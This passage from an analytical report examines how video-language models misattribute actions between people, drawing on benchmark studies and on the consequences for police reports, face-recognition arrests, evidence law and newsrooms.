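Planning raised every gaze score and lowered every actor score. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but Qwen3.5-27B's 36.8-point drop on interactions is too large for that. A longer written explanation does not necessarily come with a more reliable attribution.

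Extra context doesn't necessarily help with long videos either. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues, 2026) tested three older open models on the order in which a named character changes outfits during a television episode. When the question named a different main character, the models changed their answer in only 4% to 31% of cases, depending on the model and series. On *The Big Bang Theory*, adding subtitles lowered accuracy slightly, and choosing frames from the scenes showing the outfits didn't raise it.

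Swapping in a character of another gender changed more answers than swapping in one of the same gender, so the models were probably using gender as a rough cue. But a model has to know what Sheldon looks like before it can answer a question about him, so the test measures the ability to match names to faces as well as to follow a person.

### Adding a location and a caption

*FineBench* proposes a remedy called FineAgent, which adds information to the prompt without retraining the model:

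1. A localiser, the segmentation model EVF-SAM, takes the frames and the question and returns the coordinates of the person the question is about.
2. A descriptor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes captions for the relevant frames.
3. The base model receives the coordinates and captions along with the video and the question, and chooses an answer.

All four base models improved:

| Base model | Alone | With FineAgent | Gain |
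|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 1B | 44.1% | 52.4% | 8.3 |
| mPlugOwl-3 7B | 55.6% | 62.7% | 7.1 |
| MiniCPM-2.6 8B | 59.2% | 62.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.8% | 69.7% | 0.9 |

Most of the gain comes from the descriptor's captions. For mPlugOwl-3, the localiser alone added 2.8 points and the descriptor alone added 6.9. Together they added 7.1 points in one *FineBench* table and 8.1 in another. Both figures are below the 9.7-point sum of the separate gains, although *FineBench* describes the combined gain as larger than that sum.

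Qwen2.5-VL gains least because it is also the descriptor, so the captions add little that it could not work out itself. When the captions came from InternVL-2.5 8B, its gain rose to 1.4 points. The weaker models gained more because their captions came from a stronger model. But none of them reached the 68.8% that Qwen2.5-VL scores alone, so anyone who can run Qwen2.5-VL would do better to ask it the question directly.

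The localiser may contribute little because it supplies coordinates, which worked worse than drawn boxes or phrases in Faure and colleagues' comparison. Its effect on attribution is also unclear, because the false options in *FineBench* are actions similar to the correct one rather than the action of a neighbouring person. A better test would be to run FineAgent on the version of the actor test that identifies people by phrases and count the wrong-person answers.

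### Tracking first, then asking

Another approach is to track every person before querying the model. The system marks each person with a number or crops the frame to that person, then asks the model about one person at a time. STVG-R1 and YesTrack, described earlier, use parts of this design.

The clearest measurements of the whole design involve cups and cards. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, tested models on shell games, in which somebody hides an object under one of several identical cups and shuffles them. Their system works as follows:

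1. The model lists the objects that matter and boxes them in a few frames. The tracker SAM 2.1 then follows each one, and the system gives it a number.
2. The system looks for the moment when the evidence is visible, such as when the object disappears under a cup. It cuts a three-second clip around that moment and draws the numbers on it. If it can't find the moment, it uses the whole video.
3. The model answers one question about that moment: which numbered cup is the object under?
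4. The system uses the track to find where that cup ends up and writes the final positions as text. The model answers the original question from this text, without the video.

On computer-generated shell games, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 28% to 100%. The table shows the results on 107 real videos, where guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | Asked directly | Tracking first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6% | 51.4% |
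| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.4% | 48.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 43.0% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.5% | 71.0% |

The numbers on the cups account for only part of the gain. The question also has to be about a moment when the answer is visible. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44% on the generated games when Yang and colleagues drew the same numbers but asked the original question directly. It scored 28% when they asked which cup the object was under at the end, instead of just after it was hidden.

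For people, this would mean asking the model "which numbered person is picking up the phone?" about the seconds when this happens, and using the tracker to establish that the same person is standing by the door a minute later. Asking "what did the person by the door do earlier?" requires the model to both track the person and identify the action.

A tracker is worth adding only where it is more reliable than the model it assists. GPT-6.1 did much better without the pipeline. It also scored 91.3% on mirrored copies of the real videos, so it had probably not memorised the answers. Most of its 31 errors with the pipeline came from choosing the wrong track. On another test, about when objects are visible, a timeline computed from the tracks raised GPT-6.1's score from 52.5% to 57.7%.

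It is unclear how far these results apply to people. Unlike the identical cups, people usually look different from one another, which should make them easier to track, but they also bend, turn and block one another from view. Tracking also addresses only part of the problem. In the actor test, Qwen3.5-27B gives the other person's action in 14.5% of its answers, even though boxes already follow both people. Cropping the video to show one person at a time might reduce those errors, but it would also remove the other person's part in any interaction.

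### How a tracking error becomes a confident answer

A failure case reported by Yang and colleagues shows how an error can pass through such a system. A cube is under cup 2, and the model identifies that cup correctly. When the player's hands cross the cups, the track for cup 3 jumps onto cup 2. The middle cup now has no track, so the system miscounts the cups from the left and records the wrong position. The model then gives a clear but wrong answer, which it can't check because it no longer has the video.

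Restoring the video alongside the same text lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 100% to 38% on the generated cup games and from 51.4% to 46.7% on the real ones. The model tended to rely on its own reading of the shuffle instead of the correct tracks. A system of this kind therefore needs another way to detect bad tracks, such as checking whether two tracks cover the same object.

A confidence score may not reveal an identity switch, in which a tracker changes a person's number. For each frame, the system in *From Vision To Language through Graph of Events in Space and Time* (2025) records a person number from a tracker and an action with a confidence score from an action detector. If the tracker has swapped two people's numbers, the record can give 0.98 for "person 2 picks up a phone" when person 1 did it. The score may still be justified, because it applies only to the action. The system's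 developers found that their tracker sometimes changed the number of a person who had not moved.

Systems that summarise long videos can spread such an error further. *CAM* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores events as triples such as "man, pushes, woman". Once a character has enough triples, a language model summarises that character's traits and relationships. Across three long-video benchmarks, CAM beat the best earlier memory system by an average of 12.9 points. But if CAM treats two people as one character, its summary can describe one of them as aggressive because the other shoved someone.

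CAM's search also ignores direction when it matches people. It compares the two people in a query with the two in a stored triple in both orders and keeps the better match. A search for "man pushes woman" therefore ranks "woman pushes man" just as highly. The stored triple preserves the direction, so a later step can still tell who pushed whom. CAM can also go back to the video and may correct the record if something prompts it to check.

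### Training on answers that differ in one detail

External tools leave the model unchanged, but training could teach it to distinguish a true answer, such as "the man picks up the phone", from a false one that differs in a single detail, such as "the woman picks up the phone". This kind of false answer is called a hard negative.

Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained three older models on 1,996 questions about photographs. The questions concern position, colour, number and the roles in a relation, and each has one correct answer and two hard negatives. Besides ordinary training on the correct answer, the method penalises the model when a false answer scores too close to the true one:

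penalty = max(0, 0.5 − score of the true answer + score of the false answer)

The penalty disappears once the true answer leads by 0.5. A further term rewards the model for ranking the true answer first.

The table shows accuracy before and after training. The first two rows come from CV-Bench, an independent test, and the last from held-out questions of the same kind as the training data.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Idefics2-8B |
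|---|---|---|---|
| Position of objects | 57.6% → 60.8% | 62.8% → 85.9% | 63.8% → 69.8% |
| Counting | 53.3% → 48.2% | 63.1% → 64.2% | 61.5% → 59.0% |
| Held-out questions | 48.5% → 51.1% | 53.0% → 59.8% | 52.2% → 52.6% |

LLaVA-NeXT's large gain depended on having position questions in the training data, since training only on the other question types raised its position score by just 3.3 points. This suggests that models will need training examples about who did what to learn to attribute actions correctly.

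The hard negatives may not have caused the improvement. Training LLaVA-1.5 on the correct answers alone gave 51.3% on the held-out questions, compared with 51.5% for the full method. In a flawed early version of the method, almost all of the training signal came from placeholder tokens for the image instead of the answer, and LLaVA-NeXT's counting score fell from 63.1% to 12.6%.

As a side effect, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes more often when asked whether an object was in a picture. On the hardest set of those questions, where half the correct answers are yes, its share of yes answers rose from 43% to 62% and its accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Models in *VELOCITI* already accepted too many false captions about the wrong person, so a remedy that makes them answer yes more often could increase attribution errors.

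Chodavarapu's questions about roles can't show whether the method helps with attribution, because their false answers include statements like "the pants are wearing the man", and six models scored between 66% and 95% on a larger set without any image. A useful training set would need pairs that are equally plausible in both directions, with both people in view. The 400 training videos that Jung and colleagues used for voices partly met this standard, because neither screen position nor speaking order revealed the answer.

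### Giving the model a unit for each person

Training can also change a model's inputs or outputs. Yang and colleagues mention three systems, Elysium, VideoRefer and Sa2VA, whose developers trained video models to track, refer to or segment particular objects. A related idea is to compute a token from the region that one person occupies, which would give the language model a unit representing that person that ordinary visual tokens don't provide. This would still require a correct region in every frame, and a token computed after an identity switch would mix two people.

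*THG-Omni* (Dang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead describes each person in text. SAM 3 tracks the people, and Qwen3-VL-8B records their visible attributes, actions, emotions and interactions, each tied to a person and a time span. These records form a graph of who did what and when. For the training data, another model checks each claim against the video and sound, and human reviewers check whether claims are assigned to the right person.

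The team made 7,339 training questions from these graphs. They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on a mixture of ordinary questions, graph questions and examples in which the model decides whether a graph belongs to the video. IntentBench tests social reasoning, emotion and deception, and NExT-QA tests general video questions.

| Model and input | IntentBench | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B before training | 55.3 | 78.0% |
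| THG-Omni without a graph | 67.8 | 85.1% |
| THG-Omni with another video's graph | 67.4 | not tested |
| THG-Omni with the right graph | 71.7 | 89.5% |

Most of the gain remains when the model has no graph at test time, so training contributes more than the extra input. Ordinary training on answers probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because it lowered the NExT-QA score to 76.1%. The graph seems to add about four points, though the team ran the IntentBench conditions at different times, which makes that comparison less exact.

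The approach also has drawbacks. A separate version trained only on graph questions scored 51.5 on IntentBench without a graph, lower than the untrained model. Giving this version a short graph corrected 187 answers on NExT-QA's validation questions but made 155 correct answers wrong. Dang and colleagues checked the format of the graphs used for testing but not their accuracy, and they acknowledge that a well-formed graph can still assign an action to the wrong person.

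Neither test counts how often the model names the wrong person. The closest result is for the 25 social-reasoning questions that begin with "who" or "which", where the model went from 16 correct answers to 20. With so few questions, this is very weak evidence.

### Saying that the person cannot be determined

If a video doesn't show who took the phone, the right answer is that it can't be determined. Models have trouble giving a similar answer when nobody fits a description, as the tests with missing targets and absent film characters showed. A system could also withhold an answer when the model's confidence falls below a threshold.

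Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested abstention with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions. The model gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the system withheld answers below a threshold. When the system accepted nearly every answer, 23.6% were wrong. With a stricter threshold, it answered 63.7% of the questions, and 9.4% of those answers were wrong.

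Ortiz then cut the number of frames from as many as 18 to six. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track how much evidence the model has. The results can also be read more favourably. At the same confidence threshold, the error rate stayed at about 9% because the system answered only 53.7% of the questions. Confidence must have fallen on some questions the model would have got wrong, even though the median did not change.

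Other models' confidence scores don't help filter out errors. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about photographs but answered 55.6% correctly. Every answer fell in the top confidence band, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let all the errors through. The confidence scores were based on the probabilities of the answer tokens, which short answers may push towards 1, according to the paper.

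Neither study separates wrong-person errors from other mistakes, so it is unclear whether confidence predicts them. It may predict them poorly, because when a model attributes the man's action to the woman, the action is still in the video, and clear evidence for it could raise the model's confidence in the whole sentence.

When a question is ambiguous, the system can ask for clarification. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) instructs a model to list everyone who fits the description, find a visible feature on which they differ, and ask the user about it. For "the man in the dark coat", the model might ask whether the user means the one who is sitting. This can prevent the model from describing the wrong man, but it can't help when the user is asking who did something, such as who took a phone.

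Asking a model the same question in two ways can also identify answers that are more likely to be wrong. In the box-colour swap described earlier, up to 23% of a model's answers changed. At most one of two different answers can be right, so average accuracy on those questions can't exceed 50%. Withholding the answers that change would therefore raise the accuracy of any model that scores above 50% overall. The guaranteed improvement is small. For example, a model that is right 67.5% of the time and changes 10% of its answers would be right on at least 69.4% of the answers it still gives. The check would also miss every case in which the model names the wrong person's action both times.

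## Police work, courts and security monitoring

Police and courts hold individuals responsible for what they do, so the errors that remain after these remedies do more harm there than in most other uses. They are also hard to notice, because a report can state that a man in a grey shirt punched a shop assistant, when the man beside him did it, and still be correct about the punch, the victim, the place and the time.

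Ordinary accuracy figures can hide attribution errors. In an invented example, cameras record 1,000 incidents in a year. A system detects 90% of them and never reports one that didn't happen, but it names an innocent bystander as the agent in 10% of its reports, or 90 out of 900. Counting only incidents would give a detection rate of 90% and no false alarms.

The 10% is not an estimate. Faure and colleagues' actor test always offered the other person's action as an option, so the shares of wrong-person answers they measured don't apply to free-text reports.

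An officer who responds to an ordinary false alarm usually finds nothing and so discovers the error. In these 90 cases, the officer would find an injured shop assistant and a man who fits the description, so the error could go unnoticed.

### What the products analyse

Draft One, the most popular police report-writing tool in the United States, doesn't process images, so it can't misread who moved in the footage. Its maker, Axon, is also the country's largest supplier of police body cameras, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

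| Product | Use | What it analyses | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft One | Drafting reports | Sound, plus details from the officer | May 2026 |
| Truleo | Drafting reports | Sound | January 2025 |
| Code Four | Drafting reports, searching footage | Sound and images | Undated |
| Abel | Reducing police paperwork | Sound and images | Undated |
| Axon Vision | Alerts from live cameras | Images | April 2026 |

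The entry for Truleo comes from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, which wrote that neither Truleo nor Draft One could summarise what a video shows. The entry for Code Four comes from Carahsoft's sales material, *Code Four Solutions for the Public Sector*, and the entry for Abel comes from an article by the broadcaster A&E.

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident and whether there was an arrest, and can type or dictate further details. The software drafts a narrative from the transcript and these details, marking gaps where information is missing from the audio. The guide warns that the draft can't include anything that wasn't said aloud, and advises officers to narrate events as they happen.

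Working from sound removes one source of attribution errors, but the software can still assign speech to the wrong person. If two men are arguing and one says "he hit me", assigning the remark to the other man identifies the victim as the attacker, even though every word in the transcript is correct. Current models still make many such errors, as the tests on conversations showed. Narration by the officer helps, but the transcript then also includes the officer's own belief about who did what.

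Other sound-based systems are spreading too. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) presents a system that drafts case reports from speech transcripts, which 326 police agencies were piloting at the time. However, *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried and then stopped using a tool that automatically transcribed calls and produced summaries and draft reports.

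### Errors on record

The best-known mistake in an AI-drafted police report is an attribution error. In Heber City, Utah, an officer's camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the draft report said the officer had turned into a frog. According to OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026), the system had misinterpreted the film's audio. The draft attributed a film character's transformation to the officer.

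Nobody would believe this report, so the error did no harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that a different film could have led to a far more dangerous error. A crime drama on the same television, for example, might have put a threat or a confession in the report.

In a September 2024 memo obtained by GeekWire, a senior prosecutor in King County, Washington, described an "otherwise excellent" AI-drafted police report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. The prosecutor warned that a reviewing officer could easily miss such an error under deadline pressure. The prosecutor's office stopped accepting AI-drafted reports that year, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025).

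The Federation of American Scientists memo describes a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers generated police reports with three kinds of AI technology. The notes for one assault case recorded that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but gave no reason. The finished report stated that the victim had refused to go. The notes didn't support attributing this decision to the victim, and the error could affect how a court judges the severity of the injuries.

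A British system also added something false to a witness statement, according to *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026). The same paper warns that using a language model to correct a transcript's wording or speaker labels can introduce more errors than it removes, unless developers have trained the model for that job.

These cases establish that such errors reach drafts. They can't establish how often, because they became public only after somebody noticed them.

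### A test on British police footage

In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) published the first evaluation they know of that tests models on both the images and the sound from police body cameras. They collected 27 published recordings from 16 British forces, 118 minutes in total, and compared four systems.

Each system lists the events in a recording with start and end times and proposes who acted on whom, identifying people only by role (for example, an officer restraining a member of the public). It also transcribes the speech and labels each line as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else. GPT-5 then assigns each event to one of 16 types, such as handcuffing or an assault on an officer, and makes the final role assignments.

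| System | Utterances without the right speaker role | Reported events that the recording doesn't support | Event score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 27.7% | 13.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8% | 14.2% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 36.2% | 21.7% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 47.6% | 29.5% | 49.7 |

F1 combines the share of real events that a system found with the share of its reported events that were real. It fell to between 37.8 and 49.7 on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, which often occur in disputed incidents.

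The speaker errors are striking because the systems only had to choose between three roles, not tell members of the public apart. But the figures also include utterances that a system missed, so the share attributed to the wrong speaker is lower. Similarly, the figures for unsupported events include duplicates and events that the recording partly supports, so the share with no support is lower.

Another AI model judged which events the recordings supported. On a sample of 100 events, it agreed with human reviewers on 96. It accepted one of the 25 events that the reviewers had rejected, but with so few rejected events, the true rate of this error could be as high as one in five.

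The test doesn't measure how often a system names the wrong agent. Event F1 compares only the type of event and its timing. If two members of the public fight and a system swaps the attacker and the victim, the event type, the times and both role labels are still correct. The judge also received a written description of each event, so it might detect the swap, but the results don't separate such cases from other unsupported events.

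Role assignment is a further concern because GPT-5 can change who acted on whom without access to the recording. It receives only text from the earlier stages. Mustafa and Husain's system depends on this step most, because its image-analysis stage produces free-text descriptions and GPT-5 must then assign the roles. If a description is ambiguous about who pushed whom, GPT-5's choice of roles is a guess based on the wording and the transcript.

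In two of the 27 recordings, officers restrained a person who turned out to be the victim. A model could describe the restraint accurately but would repeat the officers' mistake if it called that person "the suspect". Models may be prone to this, given that *A³Bench* found they often mistake victims for aggressors.

The recordings are too few and too unusual for estimating error rates in everyday policing. News outlets published 24 of them, often because something had gone badly wrong, and the models may have been trained on the footage or press reports about it. No police force has used Mustafa and Husain's video system.

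### Searching footage and watching live cameras

A search result from footage is a stronger claim about people than a draft report is. Code Four suggests asking its product to "show me every time suspect #42 handled a weapon". To answer correctly, the software must find each moment when somebody handles a weapon, connect the weapon to one person, and recognise that person as number 42 in every recording. An identity switch in the tracking, or a false match between two cameras, would put a clip of somebody else in the results.

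Unlike a written summary, a search returns the clip itself, so an investigator can check who is holding the weapon. Clips that the search misses are harder to check. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* gives the example of a search for a person on a bicycle that failed to return some relevant frames.

The wording of a query can also exclude evidence. A search for every time suspect 42 handled a weapon will not return clips of other people handling one, even if the software works perfectly. Investigators would do better to search for every time anyone handled a weapon, and then identify the person in each clip themselves.

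Live alerts leave less time for such checks. Axon (2026) announced Axon Vision in April as a tool that recognises critical activity in live video and alerts an operator, who verifies the alert using nearby cameras. An alert for a fight doesn't have to single anyone out, so the operator may be left to decide who the attacker is. The risk of a machine attribution error is greater if the alert includes a description, such as "man in grey shirt attacking woman". The operator then knows whom to look for before seeing the fight, and may direct officers to him within seconds.

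France ran the best-known official trial of live alerts. A 2023 law allowed software to analyse camera images at events including the 2024 Olympics, but prohibited facial recognition. A decree listed eight things the software could look for, including abandoned objects, fires, crowd surges and people entering a closed area. The official evaluation committee reported in early 2025 that performance varied with the operator, the setting and the position of the cameras.

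The eight alert categories did not include fights or thefts. A weapon alert comes closest to an accusation, since somebody is usually holding the weapon, but no category required the software to determine who did something to whom. The French results therefore help show whether live alerts work in crowded places, but provide very little evidence about attribution.

### How a lead becomes an accusation

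Police have used face recognition for longer, and its mistaken matches led to the wrongful arrests reported in 2026. These were errors of identity rather than action, because the software returned someone who had not been at the scene.

Robert Dillon's case is the best documented. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child at a restaurant. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that, according to Dillon's lawsuit, police ran poor-quality surveillance images through a face-recognition program, which gave "a 93% match". Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Police arrested him in 2024, and he recalls an officer insisting that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot.

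The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer knew licence-plate readers had not detected Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident and that his features differed from the suspect's, but left both facts out of the warrant application. The application also allegedly omitted his denial and the poor quality of the image. On this account, the application presented a lead from the software as an identification by omitting the evidence against it.

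The sheriff's office that oversees the program told ABC News that its results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. The office blamed any officer who made an arrest based only on a photograph. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but Dillon needed nearly a year to clear his record.

Other cases have the same pattern:

- A woman from Tennessee spent six months in jail after police in North Dakota allegedly treated a face-recognition result as sufficient grounds for arrest, as McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports. US Marshals had arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).
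- In Reno, Nevada, an officer testified in January 2026 that his arrest of a man named Killinger should never have happened, because a face-recognition result needed corroboration and there was none. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes this from the complaint.
- A father in Jacksonville lost his freedom and $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A police report about him survived even though a judge had ordered the case expunged, according to Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

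CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

Attribution errors could be harder to undo than these misidentifications. Dillon could point to the distance between his home and the restaurant. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested over a fraudulent cheque, got the charges dropped by showing that he had not been at the bank. A person whom a model confuses with someone beside them has no such alibi, because they were at the scene. Their phone records, their car and even a correct face match would all support the accusation. The best evidence in their favour is the footage itself, but prosecutors may believe they have already relied on it.

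### Witnesses make the same mistake

Courts have long relied on eyewitnesses, who also sometimes attribute actions to the wrong person. In *Effects of Age and Self-Performance on Memory*, Kersten, Earles and Brymer (2021) had young and older adults watch videos of actors performing actions, then perform some of the actions themselves. A week later, the researchers tested whether the participants remembered which actor had performed each action. Young adults were better than older adults at telling the right actor from a wrong one. Both groups did worse on actions they had performed themselves.

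That last result may matter for police reports, because an officer who held down a suspect's arm could have more trouble remembering which colleague did the same. This is an inference, since the participants were not officers and watched the actions on video.

Witnesses also place people at scenes where they never were. *The more "mental miles" traveled during daydreaming task* recounts a well-known case in which a ticket agent picked a sailor out of a police line-up as the man who had robbed him. The sailor looked familiar because the agent had sold him tickets several times before the robbery. Psychologists call this unconscious transference, and it can happen even with people the witness knows by name. In a case described in *False Memories of Familiar Faces*, a family friend wrongly accused Dewey and Gerald Davis of abduction and sexual assault, and a court convicted them.

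An imperfect model can still be useful. With the footage, it could well be more accurate than a tired witness trying to remember a brawl a week later, but I know of no experiment that compares the two.

 The memory experiments and the video tests ask different questions, so their scores can't settle it.

When footage exists, though, it is fairer to compare the model with a person watching it, and people did clearly better than GPT-5.2 in Faure and colleagues' actor test. Someone else can also recheck footage months later without changing it, which isn't possible with a memory.

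Finding time to watch the footage is difficult. In a year-long London trial that Mustafa and Husain cite, 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totalling 12,212 hours. Watching them all once would take one person about seven years of full-time work. Officers in the trial reported that prosecutors and other investigators often couldn't view the footage at all.

### Whether reviewers catch the error

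Every product described here relies on a person to check its output. A common objection is that reviewers accept the software's output too readily, and the Carnegie Mellon project provides some evidence for this. Experienced police officers corrected prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order, but they missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife.

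But this doesn't prove deference, because people also overlook mistakes in other people's writing, and the memo describes no comparison with reports that officers believed a colleague had written. The exercise took place at a university, and the officers had no training in editing AI-generated text. None of the errors described in the memo involved attributing one person's action to another, which may be harder to catch than an invented knife.

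The wrongful arrests are also weak evidence of how often officers defer to a machine's suggestion. They prove that officers sometimes act on one against clear evidence, and that a written policy doesn't always stop them. The police department in Osorio's case had a rule that face recognition could only provide leads, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). But no lawsuit follows when an officer rejects a bad match, so the rate can't be estimated from lawsuits.

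In the invented example, reviewers who caught 80% of the 90 false accusations would still let 18 through. The share of wrong-person errors that real reviewers would catch is unknown. Mustafa and Husain didn't test reviewers, and they warn that a link to the relevant moment can make a claim look checked when it isn't. When a claim names the wrong person, the linked video shows an action that really happened, so a reviewer who checks only whether the action happened will approve the claim.

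Police departments can choose which of Draft One's safeguards to use. One inserts obvious errors that the officer must remove before submitting the report. Another requires a minimum amount of editing. Both can reveal an officer who doesn't read the draft, but an officer can remove an absurd sentence and reword a paragraph without checking who threw a punch. The Federation of American Scientists memo also expresses doubt that planted errors resemble real ones closely enough.

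The officer then signs a standard statement that the report is accurate to the officer's recollection. This is a weaker check than comparing the report with the footage, because reading the draft may already have changed what the officer remembers. The memo therefore suggests that departments decide whether officers should write down their own observations before seeing any AI-generated text. Writing them down first should help most with attribution, provided the officer was present. An officer who arrived after the fight has no independent memory of who started it, and neither does an investigator searching security footage.

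Careful checking also takes the time the products are supposed to save. Vendors have claimed that their products cut report-writing time by 80% to 90%, but the randomised trial that Mustafa and Husain cite found no change.

### What the law would catch

In the United States, the first legal check comes before an arrest. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Osorio's lawsuit against a detective to proceed. According to ID Tech, the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that somebody has committed a crime. This wording isn't limited to face recognition, so it could also cover a video model identifying a man as the person who threw a punch.

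A corroboration rule would give less protection against attribution errors, because so much other evidence can seem to support them. For example, the victim may confirm that there was a punch, and footage from other cameras may show that the accused man was present. The rule would catch the error only if courts required corroboration that he threw the punch.

Liability may also depend on more than the arresting officer's conduct. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that the police department's liability in the Reno case depends on whether it trained its officers properly. Training that covers only false matches would not prepare officers for a system that identifies the right people but mixes up who did what.

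Courts can exclude evidence from an improper search but don't always do so. An Ohio trial court suppressed evidence because the warrant rested on face recognition. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* argued that the detective had concealed the use of the technology and called its result an "identification". In September 2025 an appeals court reversed the suppression order and sent the case back.

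In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for public comment. It would hold machine-generated evidence offered at trial without an expert witness to the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A defence lawyer could then ask how often the system names the wrong person in similar footage. But the proposal doesn't require that figure, and a court might accept a high detection rate instead. Most of the federal rules of evidence also don't apply when a judge decides whether to issue an arrest warrant, the stage where Dillon's case went wrong.

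The European Union's 2024 AI Act is strictest about identifying people. It prohibits police from using facial recognition in public in real time, except for listed purposes such as searching for missing persons. When police use facial recognition on recordings, they can't make a decision that harms someone legally based on the result alone. The Act also requires two competent people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police.

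None of these rules applies to a system that reports who threw a punch without identifying anyone biometrically. Such a system might still count as high-risk, for example if police use it to assess the reliability of evidence. Its provider would then have to declare how accurate it is and by what measure. The provider of the system in the invented example could truthfully declare a detection rate of 90%. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

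Two US states, Utah and California, have laws specifically on AI-drafted police reports, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Both require a notice that AI helped write the report. Utah also requires the author to certify that they have reviewed it for accuracy, but this helps when the report attributes an action to the wrong person only if the author notices the error.

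California requires agencies to keep the first AI draft and a record of later changes. According to the King County memo, officers without a saved draft could never prove that a mistake came from the AI. EFF found in July 2025 that nobody could meaningfully audit the use of Draft One, though Axon's 2026 guide now lists a report on the retention of original drafts. A saved draft lets people trace a wrong name to the software once somebody suspects an error, but it doesn't prompt anyone to compare the name with the footage.

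A small addition to the certification would do that. It could require the author to record, for each alleged act, the moment in the footage when the named person is visibly doing it, or to state that the footage doesn't show who did it.

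## News reporting and public accusation

A false claim in the news is public immediately, before any prosecutor or judge has examined it, whereas one in a police file may never become public. Large news agencies mostly use AI on video for tasks other than determining who did what, but members of the public ask chatbots that question while an attack is still unfolding.

### What newsrooms use AI for

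News agencies have used AI to search their archives for years. PetaPixel's *AP Adds AI-Powered Search to its Photo and Video Licensing Platform* (2023) describes an Associated Press (AP) tool that finds photos and videos from a plain description rather than from tags alone. In March 2026, Reuters Imagen (2026), a video platform for broadcasters and sports organisations, announced automatic tagging and detection of key moments in live and archive footage.

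In *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, Reuters' technology chief, Ramachandran, writes that live events produce hours of raw footage that somebody must watch, log and cut before a client receives a clip. For the World Cup, Reuters built a system that helps turn press conference footage into edited video. Briefly's *Inside Reuters' agentic AI video experiment* reports that Reuters has also had a language model without access to the pictures pick "the best bits" for a rough edit.

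An attribution error is riskier when nobody watches the clip afterwards. An editor who searches for "man throws bottle at police" gets the clip and can check who throws the bottle. A log entry such as "man in red cap throws bottle" is more dangerous because a producer in a hurry may rely on it instead of watching. If the man beside the one in the red cap threw the bottle, the error stays in the archive, and an agency could pass it on to every client that uses the clip. An edit made without the pictures can also attribute a remark to the wrong speaker, as can a police report drafted from sound.

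News agencies differ on whether to use AI to check footage from witnesses. Digiday reports that Reuters' newsroom doesn't use it for fact-checking, partly because models have trouble separating reliable information from poor web content. AP uses OpenAI's technology to help trace uploads and work out where and when someone filmed a clip, according to OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI*. These checks don't establish which person in the clip performed an action, such as throwing a bottle.

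Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked whether each was real, and where, when and by whom it was taken. The chatbots often answered wrongly, but the test also did not cover what a particular person in a picture was doing. An editor who wants to know how often a model confuses two people still has to rely on tests such as Faure and colleagues', which use film clips.

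### Grok's answers about Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. An eyewitness filmed a man in a white T-shirt running at one of them and wrestling the gun away. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reports in *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* that officials named the man as Ahmed al Ahmed.

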